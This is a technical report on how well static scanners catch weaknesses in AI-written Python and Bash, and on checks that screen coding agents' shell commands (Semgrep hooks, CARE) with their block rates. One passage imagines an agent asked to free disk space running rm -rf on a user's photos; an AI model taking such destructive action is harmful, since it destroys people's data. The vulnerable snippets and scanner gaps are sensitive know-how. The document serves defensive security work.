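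A working exploit avoids this disagreement, but the original BaxBench exploits probably missed many insecure applications. Some applications counted as false alarms or as clean in the BaxBench figures may therefore be insecure.

### What would settle the dispute

None of these studies measures scanners on ordinary work by current coding agents, which is the code people most want to know about. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Lunghi and colleagues tested the recent DeepSeek model, but only on single files and without the tools that let an agent run its code and fix problems. Every set of labelled programs also came from tasks chosen because they tend to produce insecure code.

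This matters because the share of insecure programs in ordinary projects may be far lower. If it were 5%, and Semgrep caught insecure programs and wrongly flagged secure ones at the same rates as in the GPT-4o sample, a flagged program would have an 8% chance of being insecure and an unflagged one about 3%. For CodeQL, the chances would be 14% and 4%. But the scanners' rates in that sample probably wouldn't carry over, because ordinary code contains fewer of the calls that set off false alarms. The HumanEval result suggests how few there might be in simple code.

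A better study would start with a random sample of pull requests and scripts that agents produced in real use, not a sample selected with a scanner or a list of CWEs. At least two reviewers would label each program for every weakness they could find. They would need a written description of where the program runs and what an attacker controls, since many disagreements are about these details. Where possible, a working exploit would confirm the label. The researchers would count a scanner's finding as a hit only if it named the same weakness as the label. They would run each scanner both with its default rules and with rules an engineer had adjusted for the project.

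Measuring recall to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 insecure programs. If 5% of programs are insecure, researchers would have to label about 2,000 to find that many, reading each one twice. They could save some effort by labelling every flagged program and only a random share of the unflagged ones, but they can't skip the unflagged ones entirely, because those include all the insecure programs the scanner missed.

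How much a clean scan lowers the risk depends on how many insecure programs the scanner catches. Suppose 5% of programs are insecure. If a scanner caught 79% of those with few false alarms, as Meta's detector did on Meta's benchmark, the risk after a clean scan would be about 1%. If it caught only 5% of the insecure programs, as on SecEvalPlus, the risk would still be about 5%.

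## Which weaknesses in Python are caught and which are missed

A scanner's recall averages over weaknesses that differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. Some can be recognized from a single function call, while others depend on where a value came from, what the program uses it for, or whether a check is missing. A clean scan makes the first kind unlikely but is much weaker evidence that the others are absent.

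### Calls that are dangerous by name

Some functions are risky enough that a rule only has to match their names.

```python
settings = pickle.loads(request.body)
total = eval(request.GET["sum"])
```

`pickle.loads` rebuilds Python objects from stored bytes, and an attacker who supplies the bytes can make it run code, as with text passed to `eval`. Bandit reports every call to the functions of this kind on its list, *blacklist_calls*. The table gives some of the entries, each with a harmless use that produces the same finding.

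| Rule | Calls it reports, for example | Severity | Harmless use it also reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| B301 | `pickle.loads`, `pandas.read_pickle` | Medium | Loading a file that the same program saved |
| B303 | `hashlib.md5`, `hashlib.sha1` | Medium | Choosing a name for a cached file |
| B307 | `eval` | Medium | Evaluating a formula fixed in the code |
| B311 | `random.choice`, `random.randint` | Low | Picking a greeting at random |
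| B314 | `xml.etree.ElementTree.fromstring` | Medium | Parsing XML that the program itself produced |
| B323 | `ssl._create_unverified_context` | Medium | Connecting to a test server on the same machine |

These rules rarely miss a listed call, but they flag safe uses as reliably as unsafe ones. For example, developers of the storage system DAOS silenced a B311 warning because the flagged line was in test code. Rules for fixed settings such as `shell=True` work much the same way.

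Bandit sets severity by rule, regardless of the program. It rates any use of the old file-transfer library `ftplib` High, but rates `eval` Medium even when the text it runs comes from a visitor. It rates weak randomness (B311) Low, so a study that keeps only findings of medium severity or higher, as Lunghi and colleagues did, discards every such finding.

A list like this also needs upkeep. Bandit's developers removed the check for `input`, which ran the user's text as code in Python 2 but is safe in Python 3. And a program can have a listed weakness without making a listed call:

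```python
context = ssl.create_default_context()
context.check_hostname = False
context.verify_mode = ssl.CERT_NONE
```

The resulting connection accepts any certificate, as it would with the function that B323 reports. But the first line calls a safe function and the other two are assignments, so none of them matches the call list. An engineer can close this sort of gap in a few minutes by writing a rule for those assignments.

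### Data that a scanner has to follow

In path traversal and most kinds of injection, the call itself is ordinary and the danger comes from its argument. This page, written with the FastAPI framework, sends the visitor a report from the server's disk:

```python
@app.get("/report")
def report(name: str):
    return FileResponse("reports/" + name)
```

If a program builds a file name from a visitor's input, a visitor who asks for `../config.py` may get the application's settings file. Python programs often build file names from variables, so a rule that flagged every case would produce too many findings to review. A useful rule has to establish that the variable's value comes from a visitor.

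How the scanner can recognize the visitor's data depends on the framework. Django passes the data to the function in a parameter usually named `request`. Flask provides a `request` object that the file imports. FastAPI fills ordinary parameters from the web address, so the word `request` doesn't appear in this code. A taint rule written for Django finds no source here and reports nothing. If `report` passed the name to a helper function, the scanner would also have to follow it there, which Semgrep's free edition doesn't do.

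Bandit doesn't track how data moves through a program, so its rules for these weaknesses are approximations. Its SQL rule flags text that looks like a database query when the program joins it to something else. This catches the most common form of SQL injection but also flags harmless queries built from the program's own values. For path traversal (CWE-22), Bandit has a rule about unpacking archives but none about opening a file whose name a user chose, so saying that it covers CWE-22 could easily mislead readers.

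Log injection also depends on where data comes from:

```python
log.warning("Failed login for " + request.POST["user"])
```

A visitor can put a line break in the user name to add a false entry to the log. The risk depends on how the log is stored and who relies on it. Some logging systems make line breaks harmless, but a scanner that has only this file can't detect whether this one does.

### Safe functions used for the wrong purpose

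Sometimes the same call is good practice in one place and a weakness in another.

```python
checksum = hashlib.sha256(file_bytes).hexdigest()
stored = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

SHA-256 is a sound way to check that a file hasn't changed, but it is too fast for storing passwords. An attacker who steals the hashes can try enormous numbers of guesses, so passwords need a deliberately slow function such as bcrypt. The second line is CWE-916, but only the variable's name shows that it hashes a password. A rule could search for `password`, but it would miss the same code in a function whose input is named `value`.

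Default settings raise a similar problem:

```python
SECRET_KEY = os.environ.get("SECRET_KEY", "dev-secret")
```

Web frameworks use this key to sign the cookies that keep people logged in. If nobody sets the environment variable on the server, the site uses the key written in the code, and anyone who has the code can forge a login. Bandit has a rule for names like `SECRET_KEY` that a program sets directly to a string, but it misses this line because the string is an argument of a function call. A more specific rule could match the line, but it would also flag the same line in every project that always sets the variable properly.

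### Checks that are missing or wrong

The hardest weaknesses for a rule are those where the problem is something the programmer left out.

```python
@app.get("/orders")
def orders(limit: int = 50):
    return load_orders(limit)
```

A visitor can request ten million orders and tie up the server. The number of orders needs a limit, but that limit could reasonably be set in this function, in `load_orders`, in the database or in a separate server that filters requests. A rule can report an omission only when the missing piece has a fixed place. Bandit, for instance, can report a web request with no timeout, because the timeout is an argument of that one call.

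Missing authorization checks are usually more like the missing maximum. A team that puts `@login_required` above every page can write a rule that reports pages without it. That rule would catch a forgotten login check but miss the flaw in the invoice function discussed earlier, which has `@login_required` but still lets a logged-in user delete another customer's invoice.

In other programs the check exists but doesn't work:

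```python
if re.match(r"https://example\.com", url):
    return redirect(url)
```

This is a shorter version of the redirect mistake that both scanners missed in the study by Firouzi and Ghafari. `re.match` only compares the start of the address, so it accepts `https://example.com@evil.com`, which leads to `evil.com`. A taint rule that treats a check like this as making the address safe misses the weakness, while a rule that ignores such checks also flags programs that check the address correctly. To tell correct checks from faulty ones, a scanner has to work out which addresses the regular expression accepts and how a browser interprets them.

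When Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned "open redirect risks" or "percent-encoding bypasses" to the model that wrote the original program, it found and fixed the remaining problems. The necessary knowledge seems to have been in the model already, but someone had to name the risk before the model applied it.

### Exploits against files that scanned clean

To test what Bandit and Semgrep miss, Pourleyli and colleagues attacked 1,355 Python files in which neither scanner had reported a problem. RedCode, a benchmark that tests how coding agents handle risky code, supplied 810 of the files. Another 424 came from CyberNative, a set of vulnerable programs written by language models, and 121 came from SecurityEval.

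Bandit produced 922 findings and Semgrep 816. Together they flagged 701 files and left 654 clean. Each clean file then went through two more stages, both using GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model:

1. An agent examined the code for weaknesses. Before it could report one, it had to look up the official CWE definition. A suspected weakness counted only if at least three of five runs reported it.
2. A second agent took each suspected weakness, looked up real vulnerabilities of the same type, wrote attacks and ran them in an isolated container. A weakness counted as confirmed only if at least three of five attempts succeeded.

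The first stage produced 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files. The second stage confirmed 120 of them in 83 files, or 12.7% of the clean files. Including another 20 that were partly confirmed raises the count to 95 files, or 14.5%. The attacks failed on 208 others and gave no clear result on the remaining 46. The container had no network, which some attacks need, so a failed attack doesn't show that the code is safe.

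| Weakness | Suspected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-400, uncontrolled use of resources | 49 | 27 |
| CWE-338, weak random number generator | 15 | 15 |
| CWE-330, insufficiently random values | 14 | 14 |
| CWE-916, password hash that is too fast | 14 | 9 |
| CWE-22, path traversal | 35 | 7 |

Three more classes had six confirmed cases each: file names under outside control (CWE-73), resources without a limit (CWE-770) and missing authorization (CWE-862).

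Nearly all of these weaknesses are of the kinds that are harder to detect, because a rule would have to account for a value's source or purpose, or for missing code. The agents also identified possible code injection in several files but confirmed none. This is consistent with that pattern, because code injection in Python usually involves a call such as `eval`, and Bandit would already have flagged files containing one.

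### How much the 12.7% can support

The 12.7% reflects RedCode more than generated code in general. RedCode accounts for 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses (88%), and its programs are adversarial by design. The agents confirmed 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses in SecurityEval, the only one of the three collections that people assembled by hand from programming tasks. The other 12 confirmed weaknesses came from CyberNative, which Pourleyli and colleagues identify as model-written and whose programs are deliberately vulnerable.

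The same small model also proposed the weaknesses and judged the attacks, and no person checked its judgments. Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge that it may have confirmed its own mistakes. The model confirmed all 29 suspected cases of weak randomness, but this doesn't establish that all 29 were security flaws. It is easy to show that Python's `random` module is predictable, whether the program uses the numbers for password resets or for shuffling a playlist.

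The second agent may also have reached some verdicts without running anything. It made five attempts at each suspected weakness, but the paper reports 1,304 container runs, about 3.3 per weakness. This is a problem only if that total covers all five attempts rather than just one.

Many of the confirmed weaknesses are also mild. Resource exhaustion and weak randomness, which cover four CWE numbers, account for 62 of the 120. Pourleyli and colleagues say these are among the easiest to demonstrate and often among the less damaging. The containers had only 256 MB of memory, so a program that used too much would fail sooner there than on a normal server.

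Pourleyli and colleagues call their rate a lower bound, because the second agent attacked only what the first had suspected and the clean files may contain other weaknesses. It is a lower bound for this collection only if the confirmations are mostly right, and they think the true rate for ordinary code is probably lower. Despite these doubts, two popular scanners missed nine password-hashing weaknesses and seven path traversals, which anyone can inspect in the released files.

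### Whether Bandit really has no rule for weak randomness

Neither scanner reported CWE-338, CWE-916, CWE-73, CWE-770 or CWE-862, five of the confirmed classes, in any of the 1,355 files. Pourleyli and colleagues take this as evidence that scanner rules can leave out whole categories of weakness.

CWE-338 is missing from Bandit's findings at least partly because of labeling. It is a narrower type of CWE-330, and Bandit's B311 rule is meant to detect it. OpenSSF's *CWE-330* lists B311 as a detector for the broader class, and CWE-330 did appear among Bandit's findings in the study. Other vendors label the same pattern differently. For example, the *Insecure Randomness* rule in Xygeni's scanner carries both numbers. A count by CWE number would therefore show Bandit finding no CWE-338 even in a file where it had flagged the right line.

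The same may be true of two other classes, CWE-770 and CWE-73. CWE-770 is a narrower type of CWE-400, and CWE-73 overlaps with path traversal (CWE-22). Bandit reported both CWE-400 and CWE-22 elsewhere in the collection.

Labels can't explain why Bandit reported nothing in the 15 files, though, because any finding, whatever its number or severity, would have removed a file before the agents examined it. Either Bandit missed weak randomness in these files or the agents were wrong to report it.

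One likely cause is the length of Bandit's list. The published version of B311 names nine functions in the `random` module and leaves out several others that are just as predictable:

```python
token = "".join(random.sample(string.ascii_letters, 16))    # no finding
token = "".join(random.choices(string.ascii_letters, k=16)) # B311
```

That list comes from an earlier release than the one the study used, so the later release may have closed some of these gaps. A program could also take its random numbers from a library that isn't on the list, such as NumPy. The study counted each combination of file and CWE number separately, so if the first agent reported one line as both CWE-330 and CWE-338, that line counted twice. Reading the released files, at most 29 of them, would show which of these explanations is right.

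If Bandit's list is the cause, the fix takes one line per function. The absence of CWE-916 (password hashing that takes too little computation) is a bigger problem. The list includes MD5 and SHA-1, which are weak for most security purposes. SHA-256 is too fast for hashing passwords, but adding it would also flag every legitimate checksum that uses it.

### Do current models still write what scanners catch?

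A scanner rule that flags `eval` is useful only if models still write it. Two companies published relevant tests in 2026, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Veracode tests models on their own, without the tools that coding agents have. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model gets 80 tasks, five for every combination of four languages and four weaknesses. A comment describes a function, and the model writes it. Each function can be written securely or insecurely, and Veracode's own scanner decides which it is. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives these average pass rates:

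| Weakness | Functions that pass |
|---|---|
| Insecure cryptographic algorithm | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (injecting a script into a web page) | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

All four are within one percentage point of the spring results. On this evidence, models still write code with many weaknesses that a scanner catches.

The security company Theori instead tested complete applications with Xint, its AI-based testing product. For Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 small applications. Some were URL shorteners built from a careful specification, and the others were message boards built from a prompt as casual as "make me a simple board". The 28th was a large content management system (CMS) in PHP that AI had rewritten to make it more secure.

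The scans produced 8,827 detections, which came down to 513 after the removal of duplicates and to 434 after checking.

| Class | 27 new applications | Rewritten CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 | 22 |
| Authorization | 22 | 66 |
| Access boundaries, including path traversal | 10 | 44 |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 25 | 18 |
| Weak credentials and secrets | 18 | 0 |
| Injection of scripts, output or commands | 3 | 41 |
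| Everything else | 47 | 47 |
| Total | 196 | 238 |

Theori had expected a lot of injection and concluded that it "barely showed up". That is true of the new applications, where injection made up 3 of 196 findings, but in the CMS it made up 41 of 238, or 17%. Some of those flaws may be older than the rewrite. Theori doesn't report a scan of the earlier code, so it's unclear how many the AI introduced.

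Authorization flaws also rose from 11% of findings to 28% in the larger program. According to Xint, a check on whether a user owns a post is easy to write once, but a large application needs such checks in hundreds of places and a few get left out. This is plausible, but results from a single PHP application don't show whether the increase came from its size, the language, the rewriting or the old code.

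It is also unclear whether the 434 findings were proven exploitable. One page of the report says Theori proved they were by building an attack for each, but the list of caveats says they "are not exploit-proven" and that nobody ran live attacks. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* repeated the claim that they were proven. Xint also warns that its many high-severity resource findings are an upper limit on the real damage, because an attacker often has to fill the database with data first.

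### The worst flaws in the new applications

Most findings in Theori's new applications are of kinds that pattern rules handle badly, but most of the critical ones are not. Of the 23 critical findings, 11 involved secrets, such as signing keys that the model wrote into the code or left at a default value, and six involved debug mode or a vulnerable dependency.

Bandit reports Flask applications that start with `app.run(debug=True)`, a setting that can let a visitor run code on the server. It also reports many keys hard-coded as strings. A simple scanner might therefore catch a good part of these 17 critical flaws while missing most of the other 179 findings.

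Theori didn't run Bandit, Semgrep or CodeQL on the applications, so nobody has tested this. The keys could be defaults inside a function call, as in the `SECRET_KEY` line above. Theori's category for secrets also includes weak password storage, which Bandit often misses. Still, it is a reason not to judge a scanner only by the share of all weaknesses it finds.

### Why the two companies' results differ

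Both tests found that models usually avoid SQL injection, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that models have learned the well-documented weaknesses, which are also simpler and need less context to fix. He says resource exhaustion is harder because fixing it depends on the expected number of requests. That number is often missing from the code, so a scanner doesn't have it either.

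If Wesie is right, the weaknesses that models have learned to avoid are largely the ones that rules detect best. For example, both models and rules can easily recognise a query built by joining strings. Scanners would then become less useful as models improve, even if the rules stayed as accurate.

The studies disagree mainly about how common cross-site scripting is. In Veracode's tests, models failed 85% of the tasks where it could occur. In Theori's 27 new applications, only three findings were for injection of any kind, including cross-site scripting. Several differences between the tests could explain this gap.

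- Veracode gives a model one function to complete. Theori's agents designed whole applications and could choose a framework that makes text safe automatically before it reaches the page.
- Veracode reports how often a model fails when a task invites the weakness. Theori reports how many findings belong to each class. An application with few places to inject a script will have few such findings, however careless the model is.
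- Veracode's scanner judges a function without the rest of an application. It may count a function as insecure when later code would have made its output safe. Xint had the complete application, but it may have missed injection flaws.

The choice of models probably matters less. GPT-5.5 was in both tests, and it passed only 68% of Veracode's tasks even though it had the best score.

Veracode instead attributes the low rates for cross-site scripting and log injection to the need to follow data across many lines and files, which models do badly. Wysopal makes a similar argument for the company in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*. But each task in Veracode's test is a single function, so the model has little data to follow. A simpler explanation is that programmers seldom clean text before writing it to a log, so models seldom do so either.

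Veracode's pass rates for the four weaknesses average 49%, but it reports 56% overall. The two figures should match, because each weakness has the same number of tasks. They may cover different sets of models. The four rates also combine results from four languages, so none of them is specific to Python. Veracode's pass rates by language range from 30% for Java to 63% for Python, and the Python rate is based on 20 tasks per model, five for each weakness. Theori doesn't break its results down by language either.

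Each company's conclusions also suit its product. Veracode sells a scanner and reports weaknesses that its scanner detects. Theori sells a tool that it says can follow complex permissions through a large application, and reports that models go wrong with complex permissions.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The simplest test would be to run Veracode's scanner on Theori's 27 applications and Xint on the functions that Veracode's models wrote. If Veracode's scanner found many scripting flaws in the applications, one of the two tools would be wrong, and a person could find out which by trying the attacks. If it found few, the difference would come from how the models produced the code.

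A second step would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. Researchers could give GPT-5.5 the same Python feature twice, once as a function to complete and once as part of an application that it builds as an agent. They would then count the database queries, web pages and log entries in each version and how many of them are vulnerable. Dividing the second count by the first gives a failure rate that researchers can compare across small and large programs, which they can't do with a share of findings.

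To learn what this means for scanners, the researchers would also run Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL on the same programs and sort the confirmed weaknesses by class and severity. A rule for SQL injection is less useful if the agent wrote every query safely, but a rule for default keys that caught half of the critical flaws might be worth running even if it caught nothing else.

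## Scanning Bash scripts and commands

Coding agents do much of their work through the shell, using Bash commands to install packages, search files and start tests. They also write longer Bash scripts for jobs such as backups. Scanners cover Bash much less well than Python. Bandit scans only Python, CodeShield has no rules for shell scripts, and Semgrep's *Supported languages* still listed Bash as experimental in July 2026.

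### Why shell code is harder to analyze

Just before Bash runs a command, it replaces each variable with its contents. Unless the variable is in double quotation marks, Bash then splits the result into words and expands wildcards such as `*`. If `file` contains `old report.txt`, the command `rm $file` tries to delete two files, `old` and `report.txt`. In Python, a variable holding the same file name stays one value wherever the program uses it.

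A script can even change the characters that separate words, which are stored in the variable `IFS`. In *Scanning Shell Scripts With Semgrep*, Jambon (2021) gives the example of a script that sets `IFS` to a colon, after which `echo $PATH` prints the computer's list of program folders with spaces instead of colons. A scanner that analyzes only the source code often can't determine how many arguments a command will receive.

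A shell script does most of its work by running other programs, such as `tar`, `find` and `curl`. Each has its own options, so a scanner needs separate rules for each program. A file name can also be treated as an option. ShellCheck's *README.md* includes the case of a file named `-l`, which turns `ls *` into `ls -l`.

Bash also turns text into code more easily than Python does. `eval` runs a string as a command, and `$(...)` runs a command and inserts its output into the line, where it can become the name of the next command. Commands such as `awk`, `ssh` and `bash -c` accept whole programs as quoted arguments. In another of ShellCheck's examples, `find` inserts each file name into a small shell program, so the shell can end up running a command contained in a file name. To analyze such a line, a scanner has to parse the inner program and work out what text it will contain.

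### A backup script with five problems

This script is similar to what a model might write when asked to back up a shop's database:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
dest=$1

curl -fsSL https://example.com/backup-setup.sh | bash
rm -rf "$dest/"*
mysqldump --user=backup --password="$DB_PASSWORD" shop > /tmp/shop.sql
tar -czf $dest/shop.tar.gz /tmp/shop.sql
```

A user would run the script as `backup.sh /mnt/backups`. It downloads and runs a setup script, deletes the old backups, exports the database and compresses the result. The table is based on the tools' published rule descriptions, not on running the tools. For ShellCheck, it covers rules numbered up to SC2203.

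| Problem | What can go wrong | ShellCheck rule | Semgrep Bash rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download piped to Bash | Whoever controls the server can run any command | None known | `curl-pipe-bash` |
| Recursive delete on a variable path | If `dest` is empty, the script deletes everything it can under `/` | SC2115 | None known |
| Password on the command line | Other users may see it in the list of running processes | None known | None known |
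| Predictable temporary file | Another user can put a link at that name, so the script may overwrite a different file | None known | None known |
| Unquoted `$dest` | A folder name with a space becomes two arguments | SC2086 | Unquoted variable |

Each tool has a rule for two of the five problems, and together they cover three.

The delete line is almost identical to the example in ShellCheck's *SC2115*. If someone runs the script without naming a folder, the line becomes `rm -rf /*`. ShellCheck recommends writing `"${dest:?}/"*`, which makes the command fail when the variable is empty. That change doesn't help if someone passes the wrong folder.

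The missing quotation marks in the last line can cause data loss. If the folder is `/mnt/My Backups`, the delete command, which has quotation marks, empties it as intended. `tar` then writes the new archive to a file called `/mnt/My`, so the backup folder stays empty.

Semgrep's rule *bash.curl.security.curl-pipe-bash.curl-pipe-bash* matches the download line and suggests checking the script's checksum before running it. Semgrep labels the rule's findings as low confidence. One of the rule's test cases is the installation command for Homebrew, a popular package manager, so it also flags a command that many developers run on purpose. A finding shows that the script runs code downloaded from a server, but someone still has to decide whether it is reasonable to trust that server.

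ShellCheck's *Sitemap* includes a rule about temporary files, SC2186, but it only covers replacing the outdated `tempfile` command with `mktemp`, not using a fixed name such as `/tmp/shop.sql`. When Semgrep introduced its Bash support, its patterns couldn't match redirections such as `> /tmp/shop.sql`, so nobody could have written a Bash rule for this line.

### What the shell tools look for

ShellCheck's developers built it to help people write correct scripts. Its stated goals are to point out confusing syntax errors, commands that behave unexpectedly and pitfalls that could make a working script fail later. Security isn't a stated goal, but some of its rules prevent security problems, such as the rule against inserting file names into a shell program.

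ShellCheck also does some simple analysis of values, and it normally omits its warning about an unquoted variable if it finds that the value has no spaces or special characters. According to its documentation, this analysis can be wrong. ShellCheck has an optional check that warns about missing quotation marks even in these cases.

When Semgrep announced its Bash support in December 2021, it could parse about 92% of shell code but couldn't yet match array accesses or arithmetic. It also treated `set -eu` and `set -u -e` as different commands, although they mean the same thing. Some of these limits may have been fixed since then, but Semgrep still had only eight public rules for Bash in September 2025. Two of them concern running downloaded code, and one concerns hidden characters that disguise what code does. Others cover unquoted variables and changes to `IFS`. For Python, Semgrep advertises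 more than 710 rules in its paid collection alone.

Semgrep can also search a file as plain text, without parsing it as any language. The security company Trail of Bits used this generic mode for 11 rules about shell commands, described in *30 new Semgrep rules*. The rules flag commands such as `curl` calls that don't check the server's certificate and `ssh` calls that don't verify the server's identity. A single rule can find such a command in a Bash script, a configuration file or a string in a program written in another language.

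Trail of Bits calls Semgrep's generic mode "glorified text search" and gives an example of a false match. In a Python file with two calls to `os.system`, one of them commented out, Semgrep's Python mode reports only the call that runs, while generic mode reports both. Trail of Bits would still rather sort through a few false matches than miss a critical security bug.

SonarQube, a code quality platform, is a newer option. In *Support for Shell (sh/bash) is available in beta on SonarQube Cloud*, Troller announced 21 quality rules for shell scripts. Users soon reported false alarms. One rule required a test syntax that plain POSIX shells don't support, and another flagged unquoted variables in assignments such as `dest=$1`, where Bash doesn't split words. Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, said ShellCheck's licence prevented it from building on that tool, and that its next rules would cover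 security problems that ShellCheck doesn't address.

Alex, in *Our Shell/Bash analyzer got a serious upgrade!*, then announced seven security rules:

- Three concern encrypted connections: skipped certificate checks, outdated protocol versions and connections that may fall back to plain text.
- The other four concern unencrypted protocols, weak hash functions, loose file permissions and package installations that may run scripts.

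None of the seven clearly matches a line in the backup script. They also apply to Bash in GitHub Actions files and in Dockerfiles, which describe how to build a container, so they can check shell code that a scan of `.sh` files would miss.

### Shell commands inside Python

Models often put shell commands in Python strings:

```python
subprocess.run("uptime", shell=True)
subprocess.run("curl -k https://example.com/setup.sh | bash", shell=True)
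```

The first call reports how long the computer has been running. The second downloads a program without checking the server's certificate, then runs it. Both commands are fixed strings, so Bandit's B602 rule gives them Low severity and Semgrep's search rule doesn't flag them. These rules check whether an attacker could change the command, not what the command does.

The generic rules from Trail of Bits can search inside the string, with the same risk of false matches. Semgrep can also parse one language inside another. For example, its GitHub Actions rule *yaml.github actions.security.curl eval.curl eval* extracts the shell commands from a file and analyzes them as Bash. A similar rule could analyze fixed strings in `subprocess` calls, but not commands that the program assembles while it runs.

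### BashCoder-R1: training on ShellCheck's results

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BashCoder-R1*, used ShellCheck to train a model. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the text of about 677,000 Bash scripts, along with some general text and code.
2. It then learned from 12,334 examples, each with a task, a written plan and a solution. Every solution was valid Bash and had no ShellCheck findings.
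3. For 1,824 harder tasks, it wrote several answers to each. An automatic score compared them, and training made the better answers more likely.

The score in the third stage has three parts, each worth either 0 or 1:

**score = 0.3 × valid syntax + 0.5 × no ShellCheck findings + 0.2 × correct format**

For the last part, the answer has to contain a plan with at least three steps, followed by the code. An answer loses half of the total score for one minor ShellCheck remark.

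Yu and colleagues tested the model on BashBench, their set of 952 tasks. Of these, 773 require a single command and 179 require a longer script. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a functional test for each task, and people reviewed all the tests. These are some of the results for the longer scripts:

| Model | Valid, with no ShellCheck findings | Passes functional tests | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
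| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 12.3% | 91.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | 91.1% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.1% | 89.4% | 60.9% |
| BashCoder-R1 | 79.3% | 93.9% | 73.2% |

On single commands, BashCoder-R1 met both conditions in 90% of cases, compared with 65% for DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the other models.

Nearly all of the improvement is in ShellCheck's results. Without the third training stage, only 45% of the longer scripts were valid and free of findings, but 90.5% passed their functional tests. Using ShellCheck's results as the reward clearly reduced its findings, but ShellCheck was also the main measure of success. The study therefore has the same weakness as one that uses Bandit both to repair code and to grade it.

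Yu and colleagues call scripts without findings robust, but these scripts may still be insecure. If the model fixed the two problems that ShellCheck reports in the backup script, the script could earn the full reward for having no findings while still running downloaded code, exposing a password and using a predictable temporary file. Yu and colleagues also say that ShellCheck catches unsafe temporary files, but its rule SC2186 covers only the old `tempfile` command.

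The functional tests also seem lenient. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, passed them on 90% of the single-command tasks, but only 84% of its commands were valid Bash, so some tests must have accepted commands that failed the syntax check. Almost every capable model scored 93%, so the tests are little help in judging which one writes the most reliable commands.

In a separate comparison, six experienced administrators rated the models' written plans for 100 tasks. They judged 82% of BashCoder-R1's plans good or excellent on robustness, compared with 51% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. This is the study's only evidence of better robustness that doesn't depend on ShellCheck, but the ratings cover the plans, not how the scripts behave under attack.

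### How little is known about generated Bash

There is very little evidence about how secure model-written Bash is, or how well scanners judge it. BashBench reports how often ShellCheck flags scripts, for example 40% of the valid longer ones from Claude Sonnet 4.5. That count includes minor remarks, such as a missing option that only matters when the input contains backslashes, and nobody checked which findings were security problems.

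None of the studies discussed here compares a scanner's results on generated Bash scripts with expert labels or working exploits, as researchers have done for Python. The base rate, recall and precision are therefore unknown, so it isn't possible to calculate how much a clean ShellCheck scan lowers the risk that a script is insecure. The Python figures don't apply to Bash because the tools and typical mistakes are different.

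### Commands that are harmful without being vulnerable

A scanner looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a program do what its author didn't intend. A command can also do great damage while working exactly as written:

```bash
rm -rf /home/maria/photos
```

This command has a fixed path and correct syntax. No attacker can change what it deletes, so no CWE applies and a clean scan is the correct result. But if Maria asked an agent to free some disk space and it ran this command, she could lose her photos.

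A script can also contain a real mistake that does no harm when it runs. The unquoted `$dest` in the backup script is harmless when an agent runs the script with `/mnt/backups`, because that path has no spaces. Unlike a harmful command, which does its damage the first time it runs, a vulnerability may matter only when conditions change.

ShellCheck has a few rules that could stop harmful commands. One warns when a script deletes a system directory. Its documentation cites a bug in Bumblebee, software for NVIDIA graphics cards, in which a stray space in a path made a script delete all of `/usr`, where Linux keeps most of its programs, instead of one folder inside it. The rule cannot distinguish intentional deletions from mistakes, so the documentation also explains how to switch the warning off when the deletion is intentional, for example while preparing a separate system image.

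Deciding whether an agent should run a command therefore requires different information: what the command does, which files it affects and, ideally, what the user asked for.

### Checking an agent's commands before they run

The simplest checks block one kind of command. Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, connects Semgrep to Claude Code so that Semgrep checks each shell command before the agent runs it. He worries that a project's instructions could lead an agent to download and run a malicious script. Semgrep's official rule covers only `curl` with Bash, so he wrote a broader one that includes `wget` and other shells. In his test it blocked five dangerous commands and allowed two harmless ones. This shows that the set-up works, but seven hand-picked commands aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

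Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a broader check and tested it on far more commands. They say tools like ShellCheck report quality problems and don't decide whether a command should run. CARE makes that decision for each command in several steps:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form without running it, then parses it.
2. It gives the command four risk scores, based on its structure, the kind of program it starts, the files it touches and 139 patterns of known dangerous behavior.
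3. It combines the scores. The structure score has a weight of 0.1 and each of the others 0.3.
4. It allows a command with a total below 0.15 and blocks one with a total of 0.35 or more.
5. For a total in between, it blocks the command if some of the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise it asks a language model to decide.

The file score treats reading and writing differently. Reading a file that describes the operating system is normal, but adding a line to a system-wide startup file may not be. Reading a file that contains passwords also counts as risky.

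Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. Most of the dangerous ones came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of simulated attacks, and RedCode, the benchmark of risky code for agents. Most of the safe ones came from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands with descriptions in plain English. They compared CARE with ten alternatives, including having no check at all:

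| Check | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0.0% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer (rules) | 57.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety model) | 39.6% | 1.2% | 50 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM's safety model) | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17 ms |
| General model as judge | 67.3% | 11.3% | 46 ms |
| CARE without its model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
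| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |

The comparison isn't entirely even. IBM and Meta built their models to judge text, not shell commands. Liu and colleagues tuned CARE on other commands from the same collections, and they wrote their own version of OpenClaw4Layer from its published description.

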